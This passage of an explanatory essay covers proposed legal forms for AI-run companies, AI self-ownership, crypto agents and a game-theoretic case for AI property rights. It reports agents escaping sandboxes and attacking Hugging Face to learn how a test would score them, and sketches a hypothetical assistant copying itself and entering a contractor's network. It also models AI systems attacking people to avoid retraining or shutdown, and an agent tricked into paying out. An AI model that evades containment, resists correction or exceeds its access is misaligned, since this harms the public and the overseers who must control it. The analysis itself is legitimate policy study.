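Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue for the AIC. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs. They argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says, and that without a lawful form they will move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. An AIC, they say, would give injured people a known defendant with money and a record of what its agent did. They add that the modern corporation was also controversial when it was new.

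Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state subcommittee on the sandbox, argues that no one is clearly accountable when an agent causes harm today. That is true of anonymous software, but most businesses that use an agent are easy to identify and remain responsible for their own contracts and debts. For victims, an AIC with real capital is a better defendant than an anonymous program or an ordinary LLC with an empty bank account, but a worse one than a large company that runs the agent itself and is liable with all its assets.

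Critics focus on this last comparison. The law professor David Hoffman said the AIC "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Christopher Bruner, who teaches business law at the University of Georgia, sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could cause. Andrew Baker, another law professor, expects "an overly generous liability shield" that nobody has properly justified, TechRadar reports. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the shield would encourage owners to use riskier models.

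Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that "we're not trying to shield liability" and that the aim is to define where it falls. But a law that defines where liability falls can also shield some parties from it. If the draft's shield clause prevails over the duty to add capital, victims would bear the cost of any harm beyond an AIC's assets.

Delaware also has a financial reason to want AICs. Companies registered there pay more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Texas and Nevada are competing for the same companies. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that a new type of company would greatly increase state revenue. This does not make the proposal wrong, but Delaware would collect the fees while many of the people harmed could live elsewhere.

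The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents became public after Zeberkiewicz wrote the June draft. Callahan answered that those agents escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. He likened this to the difference between a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is sound, but the legal sandbox still relies on the owner being able to switch the agent off, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack.

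In late October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the U.S. House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. Comer said that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also suspected that hidden interests might use the rules to exclude competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he demanded documents going back to January 2025, including officials' chats with AI systems, by 9 November. Meyer pointed out that the letter came days before an election and said he would wait for the politics to calm down.

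No reply appears to have become public. Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will lose the chair in January 2027. The new chair may or may not pursue the matter.

The bill has made little progress. Griffith said in October that the AI Commission still had questions about the draft, and on 19 November Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced it. The legislature returns in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax, it would need votes from three fifths of each chamber's members.

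### Which AI did it?

Delaware's draft assumes that everyone can identify the company's manager. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) considers a harder situation, in which it is unclear which AI system caused the harm or even how many systems were involved.

In one hypothetical case, a household in 2030 lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and the other systems all claim to have followed the household's instructions. One agent that approved part of the plan cannot be traced to anyone.

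Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identity to deal with such cases. Thin identity links each act of an AI system to a human, much as banks must know who is behind an account. Thick identity identifies a lasting AI agent with reasonably consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved and gives it a reason to behave differently.

Thin identity alone would be enough if people could foresee and prevent whatever their agents did. As agents work for longer with less supervision, they will sometimes cause harm without telling anyone. Fining the owner does little to prevent an act she could not have stopped. In such cases, Arbel and colleagues want the law to act directly on the agent by taking away resources it needs. They claim only that systems with goals can respond to incentives, not that AI systems are conscious.

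The proposed Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI systems run. Like an AIC, it can hold property, make contracts and appear in court. A contract or payment legally counts as the A-corp's own only if it bears the company's secure digital certificate. The owners give this certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to spend $500 on advertising but not to borrow money.

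The certificate provides thin identity because it links an act to the A-corp and the A-corp to its owners, who must be identifiable human beings. That requirement would rule out the circular chain of ownership that Delaware's draft leaves open. The owners might have to pay if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, the A-corp would have to pay from its own assets.

Thick identity is supposed to develop without anyone designing it:

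1. An AI agent needs resources for almost any goal, above all computing power, without which it cannot run.
2. A-corps hold those resources, and an agent can use them only with an A-corp's permission.
3. The AI managers therefore have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and to monitor the rest.
4. A-corps whose managers choose badly waste their resources and close. Those that survive pursue fairly consistent goals.
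5. Because damages would reduce the resources available for those goals, the managers take care to avoid causing harm, even if they attach no value to obeying the law.

### Would penalties deter an A-corp?

The first step assumes that agents look after resources because they need them later. Existing agents don't do this consistently. Claudius, which ran Anthropic's office shop, often sold goods too cheaply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how a test would score them, so a fine would probably have meant little to them. More capable agents in simulated businesses accumulate money, so the assumption may become more realistic. However, this would apply only to agents whose goals extend beyond the current task.

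The second step fails if agents can get computing power elsewhere, such as by running on a user's own computer or breaking into someone else's. The certificate also works better for contracts than for many other harms. The household's agents could have guessed a neighbour's network password and done the same damage without one. Investigators could still trace the act if every data centre recorded which A-corp had paid for the computing power, but that would require rules for the whole industry. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

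Copying also makes deterrence harder. Suppose copies of one model manage 100 A-corps of equal size and all pursue the same goal. If one A-corp breaks the law in a way that helps the others and a court takes everything it has, the copies lose only 1 per cent of the resources serving that goal. They might consider that loss acceptable. A penalty on one company deters them only if each copy cares mainly about the company it manages, or if the court can penalise all 100.

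The argument that badly run A-corps will close is plausible, since ordinary businesses also fail when employees steal from them. But competition removes companies for losing money, not for harming people, and an A-corp with perfectly consistent goals could still profit from harm that nobody traces to it. Badly run A-corps would also take time to close, and people would suffer the effects in the meantime.

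Even an A-corp that responds rationally to penalties cannot lose more than it owns. If it holds $1 million, it would lose that $1 million whether it caused $10 million or $100 million in harm. Thick identity helps a court penalize the right company, but it doesn't increase the amount that company can pay.

### Ten companies instead of one

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, examines the question of capital in a paper on legal personhood for AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) outlines his argument. He treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when the companies that receive it would still take enough care. Unlike an ordinary company, an AI-run company costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many small companies.

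Suppose an AI-run delivery business has $1 million of capital and causes an accident that does $10 million of harm. If the business is a single company, the victims can recover $1 million, or 10 per cent of their loss. If the owner has divided the capital equally among ten companies, only the one that caused the accident has to pay, and the victims recover $100,000, or 1 per cent. The owner has the same vehicles and total capital in both cases, but dividing the business saves her $900,000. According to Zucca, an owner keeps most of this protection from liability even if each company contains a few units of the business. With five companies, for example, the victims would recover $200,000, or 2 per cent.

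Splitting also weakens the owner's reason to prevent accidents. If a precaution lowers the yearly chance of an accident by Δ*p*, the harm is *H* and the responsible company's capital is *K*, the precaution saves

Δ*p* × *H* for everyone together, but only Δ*p* × *K* for the owner

whenever *K* is smaller than *H*. Say that better sensors cost $100,000 a year and reduce the chance of the accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. They prevent $400,000 of harm in an average year, so they are well worth buying. The owner of the single company saves only $40,000 by buying them, and the owner of the ten companies saves $4,000. Neither has a financial reason to do so.

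Delaware's sandbox would limit splitting, because each innovation needs its own application and the committee could refuse a plan for ten companies. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into permanent law if the trial goes well. The minimum capital would then be the main obstacle to splitting. If each AIC had to hold $1 million, splitting into ten would be expensive because it would take $10 million, but the victims of each accident could still recover only $1 million.

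### One defect in many companies

Insurance could cover harm that exceeds a company's capital, and it works well when accidents are independent. If 1,000 companies each had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $1 million loss, their insurer would expect about ten claims a year and would face more than 20 less than once in 500 years. With $20 million, it could pay all the claims in nearly every year.

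Zucca's second problem is that many AI-run companies would use the same underlying model. If the 1 per cent is the chance that a defect in the model causes all 1,000 losses at once, the average is still ten claims a year, but all 1,000 claims would come together, on average once every 100 years, and cost $1 billion. The insurer with $20 million could pay 2 per cent of that. Real companies would fall between these extremes, since they would use several models and give them different tasks.

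A company that only uses the model can do little about such a defect. The developer alone can reliably prevent it, but under present rules pays for only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender makes loans and sells the risk in bundles to investors. The developer passes on risk as the lender does, but the victims, unlike the investors, never agreed to take it and cannot charge for it.

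Regulators make lenders keep at least 5 per cent of the risk of the loans they bundle, so that they have some reason to lend carefully. If an AI-run company pays $1 million of a $10 million loss, a 5 per cent share of the rest would cost the model's developer $450,000. Zucca calculates that efficient care would require the developer to bear nearly all of the remaining $9 million, or the full $10 million if nobody can observe how much safety work it does. He notes that the 5 per cent rule serves a different purpose, so the gap between present practice and his standard doesn't mean that regulators set the figure wrongly.

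### Failures too rare to count

Zucca's third problem concerns capital rules meant to keep companies solvent. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5 per cent standard, under which an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Under a rule like this, the risk of a very rare disaster can add nothing to the capital a company must hold.

Suppose a shared defect has a 0.4 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A company with $20 million of capital could still meet the 99.5 per cent standard, because the standard allows a 0.5 per cent chance each year of losses greater than the company's capital. Removing the defect would not change the amount of capital the company must hold. It would save the company an average of $80,000 a year, which is 0.4 per cent of its capital, but it would save society an average of $4 million a year, fifty times as much.

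Delaware's capital test is worded differently from the insurance standard. It counts contingent liabilities (debts that depend on a future event) and requires enough capital for the type of business. A regulator could read those words to cover rare disasters, but the draft does not require that reading.

### Zucca's remedies

Zucca thinks AI-run companies can have limited liability and still take proper care if the law makes three changes. Courts would add up the assets of all companies under common control, so owners could no longer protect themselves by dividing a business. Developers would be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and would have to hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention as well as whether they keep companies solvent.

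In the delivery example, adding up the assets would make the ten companies' combined $1 million available to the victims again. The owner would lose the advantage of splitting the business, but $9 million of harm would remain unpaid. It would also require finding out who controls each company, which a circular chain of LLCs would make harder.

Developer liability could cover much of the rest without anyone having to solve the responsibility gap, because a law can make a developer pay for a defect that no reasonable test would have found. A court would find it harder to decide whether there was a defect. If a delivery company told its agent to ignore speed limits, the company would be mainly at fault, but in many cases the instructions and the model would both contribute to the harm. Developers that release their weights for free might also be unable to raise the necessary capital, and some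 would stop releasing them.

Delaware's draft contains none of these changes in full. It leaves developers liable under whatever other law applies, and the committee could impose conditions on each AIC it approves. The Secretary of State could set a high minimum capital requirement, though that would discourage some of the companies whose fees Delaware hopes to collect.

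## What would an AI system own if it owned itself?

Delaware's AIC and the proposed A-corp would each belong to someone other than the AI agent, however much the agent decided. A self-owning AI system would have no other owner. Philosophers have argued about self-ownership for more than three centuries, but they had human beings in mind.

### Rights over oneself

John Locke wrote in 1689 that every man has a property in his own person. He inferred that a man also owns his labour and can make unclaimed land his by working on it. Robert Nozick drew on Locke in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and argued that taxing a person's earnings is on a par with forcing her to work. G. A. Cohen, who criticised Nozick, defined a self-owner as someone who morally has all the rights over herself that a slaveholder legally has over a slave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, self-ownership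 gives people the kind of control over themselves that they might have over possessions.

Locke limited these rights. He thought that people belong to God because God made them, so they may not destroy themselves or sell themselves into slavery. If makers own what they make, an AI system belongs to its developer. By the same reasoning, parents would seem to own their children. Locke replied that parents do not really make a child, since they do not know how to put one together. Developers cannot fully explain what training puts into a set of weights either, so his reply might seem to free AI systems as well. But Nozick pointed out that, by that standard, someone who plants a seed and waters it would not own the tree.

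Nozick's argument also relies on the conviction that nobody should be another person's slave. That conviction applies to an AI system only if the system matters morally for its own sake, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems do. A legislature could still grant AI systems self-ownership rights for practical reasons, but it would first have to decide what those rights were.

### Honoré's eleven incidents

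In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed eleven "standard incidents" of ownership, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* explains. An owner may possess a thing, use it, manage its use by others, take the income from it, and consume or destroy it. She is protected against anyone taking it, she can transfer it, and her rights do not expire. When other people's rights over the thing, such as a tenant's under a lease, come to an end, they return to her. She may not use it to harm others, and her creditors can take it if she does not pay her debts.

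The table applies the list to a model whose weights only the developer holds.

| Question | Honoré's incident | Today | If the system owned itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Use and management | The developer, and customers on its terms | The system, and anyone it agreed to work for |
| Who may change it? | Management and capital | The developer | The system, or a programmer it hired |
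| Who may copy it? | None that fits well | The developer | The system |
| Who may sell it? | Transfer | The developer | The system, unless the law forbade it to sell itself |
| Who earns from it? | Income | The developer | The system |
| Who may destroy it? | Capital | The developer | The system |

For software, the right to copy may be worth more than all the other rights of ownership, though the owner of an umbrella, to use Honoré's example, has little need for it.

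One incident of ownership is that creditors can take an owner's property to pay the owner's debts. Suppose an AI agent owes $50,000 and has $10,000. If it owned itself the way a person owns ordinary property, a court could auction its weights, and the agent would then belong to the buyer. Modern law does not let creditors seize people or let people sell themselves. People's rights over themselves are therefore safer than ordinary ownership but narrower, and a legislature would have to decide which of the two kinds of rights an AI system should have.

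### Which part is "itself"?

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist from New Zealand, created Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said he was unsure whether the agent was the model, the ideas that people spread, or the bot, whose output he helped to choose. Ethereum's *ERC-7857*, a technical standard for trading AI agents as digital tokens, covers an agent's model, its memory and the definition of its character, but not its money or the machine it runs on.

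If an agent owned its weights, it could decide who may run, retrain or copy the model. This right looks the most valuable but is the hardest to enforce, because someone with another copy of the weights can use the model without taking the agent's copy.

A running copy is the model operating on a particular computer. Owning it would mean that nobody else could lawfully interrupt it. But it stops if the computer loses power, so the right would be worth little unless somebody also had a duty to keep the computer on.

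An agent's stored memory is the notes, messages and records it keeps between tasks. Two agents with the same weights differ largely in what these files contain. Anyone who can edit a shopkeeping agent's customer records can change how it treats customers without changing its weights. An agent that owned its memory would have some protection against such edits.

Account keys are the passwords and secret numbers that authorise payments and messages. An agent that holds them has immediate power over money, but so does anyone with a copy, because a payment network cannot distinguish the agent from a thief who uses its key.

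A customer who rents a computer has only a contract, which the supplier can usually end. An AI agent that bought its own computer would be in a more secure position, but it would still rely on other people to house and power the machine.

Political philosophers have noticed a similar weakness in human self-ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if other people own everything else in the world, a self-owner needs their consent to do anything, because any action would involve their property. Her rights over herself may then be merely formal. An AI agent without a computer is worse off than a person without land, because the person's body keeps working for a while, whereas the agent can't run at all.

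### A thousand copies

Suppose a developer trains a model, keeps the weights and lets the public download them. A thousand copies run as agents, each with its own memory and wallet. A legislature then declares that the model owns itself.

If an AI system has a thousand copies and each is an owner, they all have the same claim to identical weights and none can exclude the rest. Any of them can also create more owners overnight. If the copies form a single owner, they need a way to make decisions together, and voting would not work because one copy could make 1,001 more of itself and control 1,002 of the 2,001 votes.

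The developer and the public still have the weights. To give the agents exclusive ownership, a court would have to make them all delete their copies, and it could not check whether they had. If they kept their copies, most of Honoré's incidents of ownership would lose their value. The agents could change only their own copies. They could not destroy the model, since other copies would survive, and nobody would pay them for weights that are free to download.

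A better rule would tie ownership to what differs between the agents. Each would own its memory, wallet and contracts, while the weights would be more like a language, which nobody owns but people use to earn a living. The rule would fail if someone also copied the memory and the wallet's key. Two agents would then have the same history and access to the same $500, and whichever spent it first would leave the other with nothing. The law would need a way to decide which one was the owner, such as an official register or the lasting goals that Arbel and colleagues call thick identity.

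### Holding the keys

Software can control money without legally owning it, just as a thief can spend money she does not own. Banks open accounts for people and organisations, but anyone or anything with the right key can spend from a cryptocurrency wallet. In self-custody, the software alone holds the key.

The main difficulty is making sure that no human has kept the key. For this, developers can use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an agent called TEE_HEE that had exclusive control of an X account and an address on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its creators put the account's credentials and the address's private key under the control of such hardware.

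The hardware protects the key, but it does not keep the agent running. Whoever has the computer can unplug it, and X can close the account. If the only copy of the key is on the machine and the machine fails, no one can get the money, including the agent. Security researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from hardware of this kind.

*Sovereign Agents* (2026) reports that people in blockchain communities increasingly call some AI agents "self-sovereign" because they hold private keys and can pay for their own computing. The term describes the agents' custody of keys and gives them no legal status.

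### Cars, forests and crypto agents

The idea goes back at least to July 2011, when a member of a Bitcoin forum proposed software that would move around the internet with its own wallet, buying hosting and selling services. *terra0* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) recounts the discussion. Another member, Gregory Maxwell, described a file-storage program that would charge by the day and delete files when the money paid for them ran out. When it was ready to copy itself, it would invite people to bid for the chance to set up the copy, because it could not find a new host by itself.

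Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer and Bitcoin developer, later imagined taxis that own themselves. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, he describes cars that bid for passengers, pay for fuel, insurance and repairs, and hire programmers to improve their code. A car would try an update on half its trips before deciding whether to keep it. Successful cars would pool their savings to order a new one from a factory, and the new car would repay this "birth loan" from its profits. A car that ran out of money and fuel would be available for salvage.

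Hearn offered this as a thought experiment and was not trying to build it. Nobody would hold the key to the car's wallet, but an insurer or a garage could stop the car by refusing to serve it. Hearn also expected some people to refuse to deal with machines. David Bailey, a car industry expert, doubted that the cars would survive, because large fleets could buy and operate vehicles more cheaply.

Seidler and his co-authors, at an art university in Berlin, applied the idea to a forest. The founders would buy land and sign it over to a program on a blockchain in return for tokens that recorded what the forest owed them. Every six months the program would use satellite pictures to work out how many trees it could sell without shrinking the forest. It would sell licences to fell them and use the money to buy back the tokens. Once the program had bought back all the tokens, the forest would be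 its own sole shareholder. But in the simplest version, the founders still had to adjust the program, so they could also have changed its rules or stopped it.

The group tested parts of the system on a piece of forest in Brandenburg but found satellite images far too expensive for such a small area. They moved on to a camera and a shelf of 100 plants. When people objected that the forest was not really managing itself, Seidler agreed. "It's a program that somebody has written," he told RESET, a German website about technology and sustainability.

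Autonomous Forest, a newer project by the same group, has real land with an ordinary legal owner. NEORT's *Autonomous Forest* reports that the project acquired two plots near Beelitz, outside Berlin. Peaster (2025) explains in *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* that a German non-profit association holds title to the land and manages the finances. People who buy digital tokens and lock them up can vote on what the association does, and it must follow their decisions if they are lawful and fit its mission. The association's officers can therefore spend the money, and members could replace the software without losing the forest.

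Truth Terminal became rich because people traded joke cryptocurrencies its posts had inspired or promoted. Wallets linked to the bot and to Ayrey were worth up to $66 million at their peak, according to *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human*. But the bot only produces text, and IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, an entry in a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed its wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar body. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. Withdrawals from that gift need approval from both Ayrey and a council, according to *Truth Terminal*, an online article about the gift.

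Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of one of these currencies privately, on condition that the buyer held them responsibly (Jakobson, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*). So people can move the money, and Ayrey could presumably switch the bot off. According to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), he is building a non-profit foundation to look after the bot's autonomy until governments give AI systems legal rights.

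Freysa comes closer to self-custody. This agent guarded a pool of prize money while players tried to talk it into paying out. Plisio's company blog post *Freysa AI Explained* claims that even the people who deployed the agent cannot override its wallet. The blog post *Freysa*, by onchainlu, describes the agent creating keys and signing payments inside sealed hardware, while ordinary software outside sends the signed payments to the network. If both descriptions are right, the operators could not spend the money but could probably stop the agent from spending it by shutting down the outside software.

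According to The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*, a player won the first game without needing the key, by misleading Freysa about what its payment function did. Self-custody protects an agent's money from seizure, but people can still persuade the agent to hand it over.

### Paying its own way

Suppose an agent earns $100 a day and pays $80 for computing. It saves $20 a day, or $600 in a month, which would buy seven and a half days of computing if its income stopped. If its income fell to $70 a day instead, it would lose $10 a day and could continue for 60 days.

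In this narrow sense the agent supports itself, but it depends on suppliers that can refuse to deal with it. Its hosting company may close the account because it has no identifiable customer. The agent could then have $600 but no computer to run on. It would have to find another host before the first one cut it off, and a host that knew this could charge more. If computing cost $100 a day, the agent would have nothing left to save.

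The agent would also face competition if its weights were public. Anyone could run the same model for $80 a day and offer the same work for $85. The agent would have to match that price, and with enough competitors its income would fall towards the cost of computing. It could keep earning more only if it had something the others lacked, such as customer records or a good reputation.

### Software without a traceable owner

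Such an agent could also outlast any record of who made it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers how property law would treat it. He asks which person or company should own the agent, and in his analysis it never owns itself.

If somebody can trace the agent to its maker, Fagan applies accession, the rule that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. The owner of a cow, for instance, owns its calf. Fagan imagines a company called Parent that tells an AI agent to make a profit, and the agent secretly sets up its own business using inventions it has found. Even if the law allowed such a business, Fagan would give it to Parent, because the agent could not have done anything if Parent hadn't created it. He notes that David Hume offered a reason for the opposite answer, which is that one part of a combined thing may count for more because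 it is more separate and independent. Fagan chooses the rule that he thinks benefits society more, arguing that companies would invest less in useful agents if they could not keep what the agents produced.

Accession may not work if nobody can trace the maker. An owner might lose track of an agent, an agent might create another without leaving a record, or someone might hide the connection to avoid tax and liability. Fagan worries that untaxed software could undercut businesses that pay tax. He thinks making the agent a legal person would not solve this, because the agent could hide its income in untraceable copies.

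Ownership then depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would usually give it to that firm. If it runs in a large commercial cloud, he prefers first possession, the rule for wild animals, so the first person to capture the agent would own it. The cloud company gets no priority, because it did nothing to attract the agent and has no special reason to improve it. Capture would mean gaining decrypted access to the code, which is easy to verify. Current law forbids breaking into cloud accounts, so legislators would have to allow it for this purpose.

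Sometimes capture would cost too much. If a program is worth $50,000 to a buyer and decrypting it costs $70,000, nobody will try. A public bounty of $25,000 would make capture profitable, and the government should pay the bounty if taxing the agent or stopping its harm is worth more than the net cost of capture. If malicious software runs on a private server, the server's owner can turn off the power.

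Under Fagan's rules, an agent in sealed hardware that lost its last link to a person would belong to whoever first broke in, rather than becoming free. These rules fit animals better than software. A hunter who catches an elk removes it from the forest, but when someone decrypts a program, other copies may still be running, and each could have a different captor. A maker who pretended to lose an agent but kept its key could also easily claim it first, although she would then have to pay its taxes.

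### Buying freedom

Slaves in ancient Rome were property, but some bought their own freedom. A slave who traded with a *peculium*, a fund that his master let him use, could save part of the profits and offer them for his freedom. The fund already belonged legally to the master, so he was being paid with his own money. Many masters agreed because the hope of freedom made slaves work harder and the payment could buy a replacement. Slaves generally could not enforce these bargains, but emperors in the second century made an exception for cases where someone bought a slave with the slave's own savings and then refused to free him as promised.

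An AI agent could follow the same steps. Its developer would give it a fund to trade with, take most of the profits and agree on a price for giving up its rights over the agent. The forest that buys back its tokens is a version of this plan. A freed Roman slave often still owed his former master respect and some days of work, and a developer might likewise keep a share of the agent's later income.

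The price would be harder to set. A master who freed one slave lost one worker, but a developer who gave up one copy of a model would lose almost nothing, because it could start another. If it gave up all its rights in the model, it would lose everything the model could earn. Suppose only the developer has the weights and asks $1 million for them. The agent that saves $20 a day would need about 137 years to buy them. A thousand copies that pooled their savings would need 50 days, but they would then have to settle which of them owned the weights.

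A developer may also gain nothing by promising an AI agent its freedom. Masters could use such a promise to motivate slaves because slaves already wanted to be free, but a developer can train a model to work hard without it. Freeing a slave also meant losing his forced labor, whereas a developer that freed an agent but kept the weights could run the same model again right away.

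## Would property rights for AI systems make people safer?

A developer has little commercial reason to let an AI agent keep what it earns, but a government might have a safety reason. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that capable AI systems would be less dangerous if they could make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, also helped write the A-corp proposal.

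The idea is unpopular. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said that AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Brakel opposes such rights and works for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI.

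### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that have moderate power, can predict how people will react, and have goals that partly conflict with people's. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a fight. Under present law, its owner may retrain it or switch it off at any time. The owner will often want to, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. A system that expects to be retrained or switched off has a reason to stop people first, and if people expect it to resist, they have a reason to act quickly.

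In the model, each side has two choices. For people, "attack" means switching the AI system off, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI system, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. The numbers are illustrative, and only the relationships between them matter.

| | People attack | People leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI system attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
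| **The AI system leaves people alone** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If the AI system expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. If it expects them to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked.

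Threatening to punish the AI system would not help, because a system that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose. A law against switching it off might work better. In the model, people under such a law still make the system work for them, but they have to treat it less harshly and so gain less. If people gain *T* by dominating a system that does not fight back, and the law transfers *x* of that gain to the system, then the system will obey only if *x* is more than 1,000, its payoff from fighting. People will keep it working for them only if *T* − *x* is more than 3,000. Otherwise they would do better to leave it alone, and it could then gain by attacking them.

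Both conditions can hold only if *T* is more than 4,000. For example, when *T* is 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 keeps the peace. People would also be tempted to repeal the law, since they would lose whatever the AI system gained from it.

### How trade changes the calculation

People and AI systems could not solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be able to enforce it. But courts can enforce small, ordinary contracts. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

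In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained from a successful surprise attack. An attack would end the trade, so both sides do better by continuing. The right to hold property matters because an AI system gains nothing from a contract if someone can take its earnings. The right to sue matters because people who were free to destroy the system could make threats instead of offers.

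Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence between people less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence all concerns humans, who have similar abilities and cannot copy themselves. Trade does not guarantee peace among humans either, since the European powers traded heavily with one another before going to war in 1914.

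### What the model needs

Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that future gains count for less than present ones. They write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary before trade paid better than attack. But if future gains count for much less, or trade is likely to end soon, no number of exchanges will be enough. Suppose that each exchange is worth *g* and that after each one there is a chance *q* that trade ends for good. On average, trade is then worth *g*/*q* in total, and it beats an attack worth *A* only if

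*g*/*q* > *A*

With *g* at 3 and *A* at 5,000, *q* must be below 0.06 per cent. The table starts with *q* at 0.05 per cent, or an average of 2,000 exchanges, and changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Average total from trade | Value of a surprise attack | Which pays better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 5,000 | Trade |
| The chance that trade ends rises to 0.1 per cent | 3,000 | 5,000 | Attack |
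| Each exchange is worth 2 instead of 3 | 4,000 | 5,000 | Attack |
| The other side has grown richer, so an attacker can seize more | 6,000 | 7,000 | Attack |

The last change matters because Salib and Goldstein fix the value of an attack at 5,000, no matter how long the two sides have traded. If trade makes people rich, and an attacker could take that wealth without destroying much of it, the temptation to attack would grow with each trade.

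Even when trade is worth more than conflict, each side does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein call this kind of game a stag hunt, in which cooperation is worth more, but only if the other player cooperates too. Larger gains from trade can make up for some distrust. When trade is worth 6,000, it is the better choice only if each side thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. When trade is worth 10,000, that chance only has to be below five in six.

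The model also assumes that property rights would be enforced. A judge would have to order a company to pay an AI system that the company would rather delete, and governments would have to respect the system's property even when voters resented it. The model treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another, but a single company could destroy the trust that everyone else relied on by secretly retraining an agent after promising not to.

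The argument also applies only to systems of moderate power. People can control a weaker system without giving it anything, and a much stronger one could take what it wanted and lose almost nothing. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were able to pause their agents, which suggests that those agents were still weak enough to control. Giving such systems rights would have little direct effect on safety.

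### Would people have anything to sell?

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something that AI systems want. People could sell land, computers and power stations, but once those were sold, they would have to sell their work.

People's work would not necessarily be worthless if AI were better at every task, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

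AI systems can copy themselves, so they would not run short of time, but they might run short of specialised computer chips. A system that needed every chip for mathematics might pay people to look after its servers instead of using chips to control repair robots. People do not need those chips to live. If energy were the scarce resource, the argument would fail, because people also use energy and the AI system could do more with it than they could. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

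Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a decent wage. An AI system would never pay a person more for a repair than it would spend doing the job itself. If cheaper chips cut that cost from $300 to $3, the most a person could earn for the repair would also fall from $300 to $3. She might still have work but not earn enough to live on, and the AI system would lose little if the trade ended.

### Owners that never stop saving

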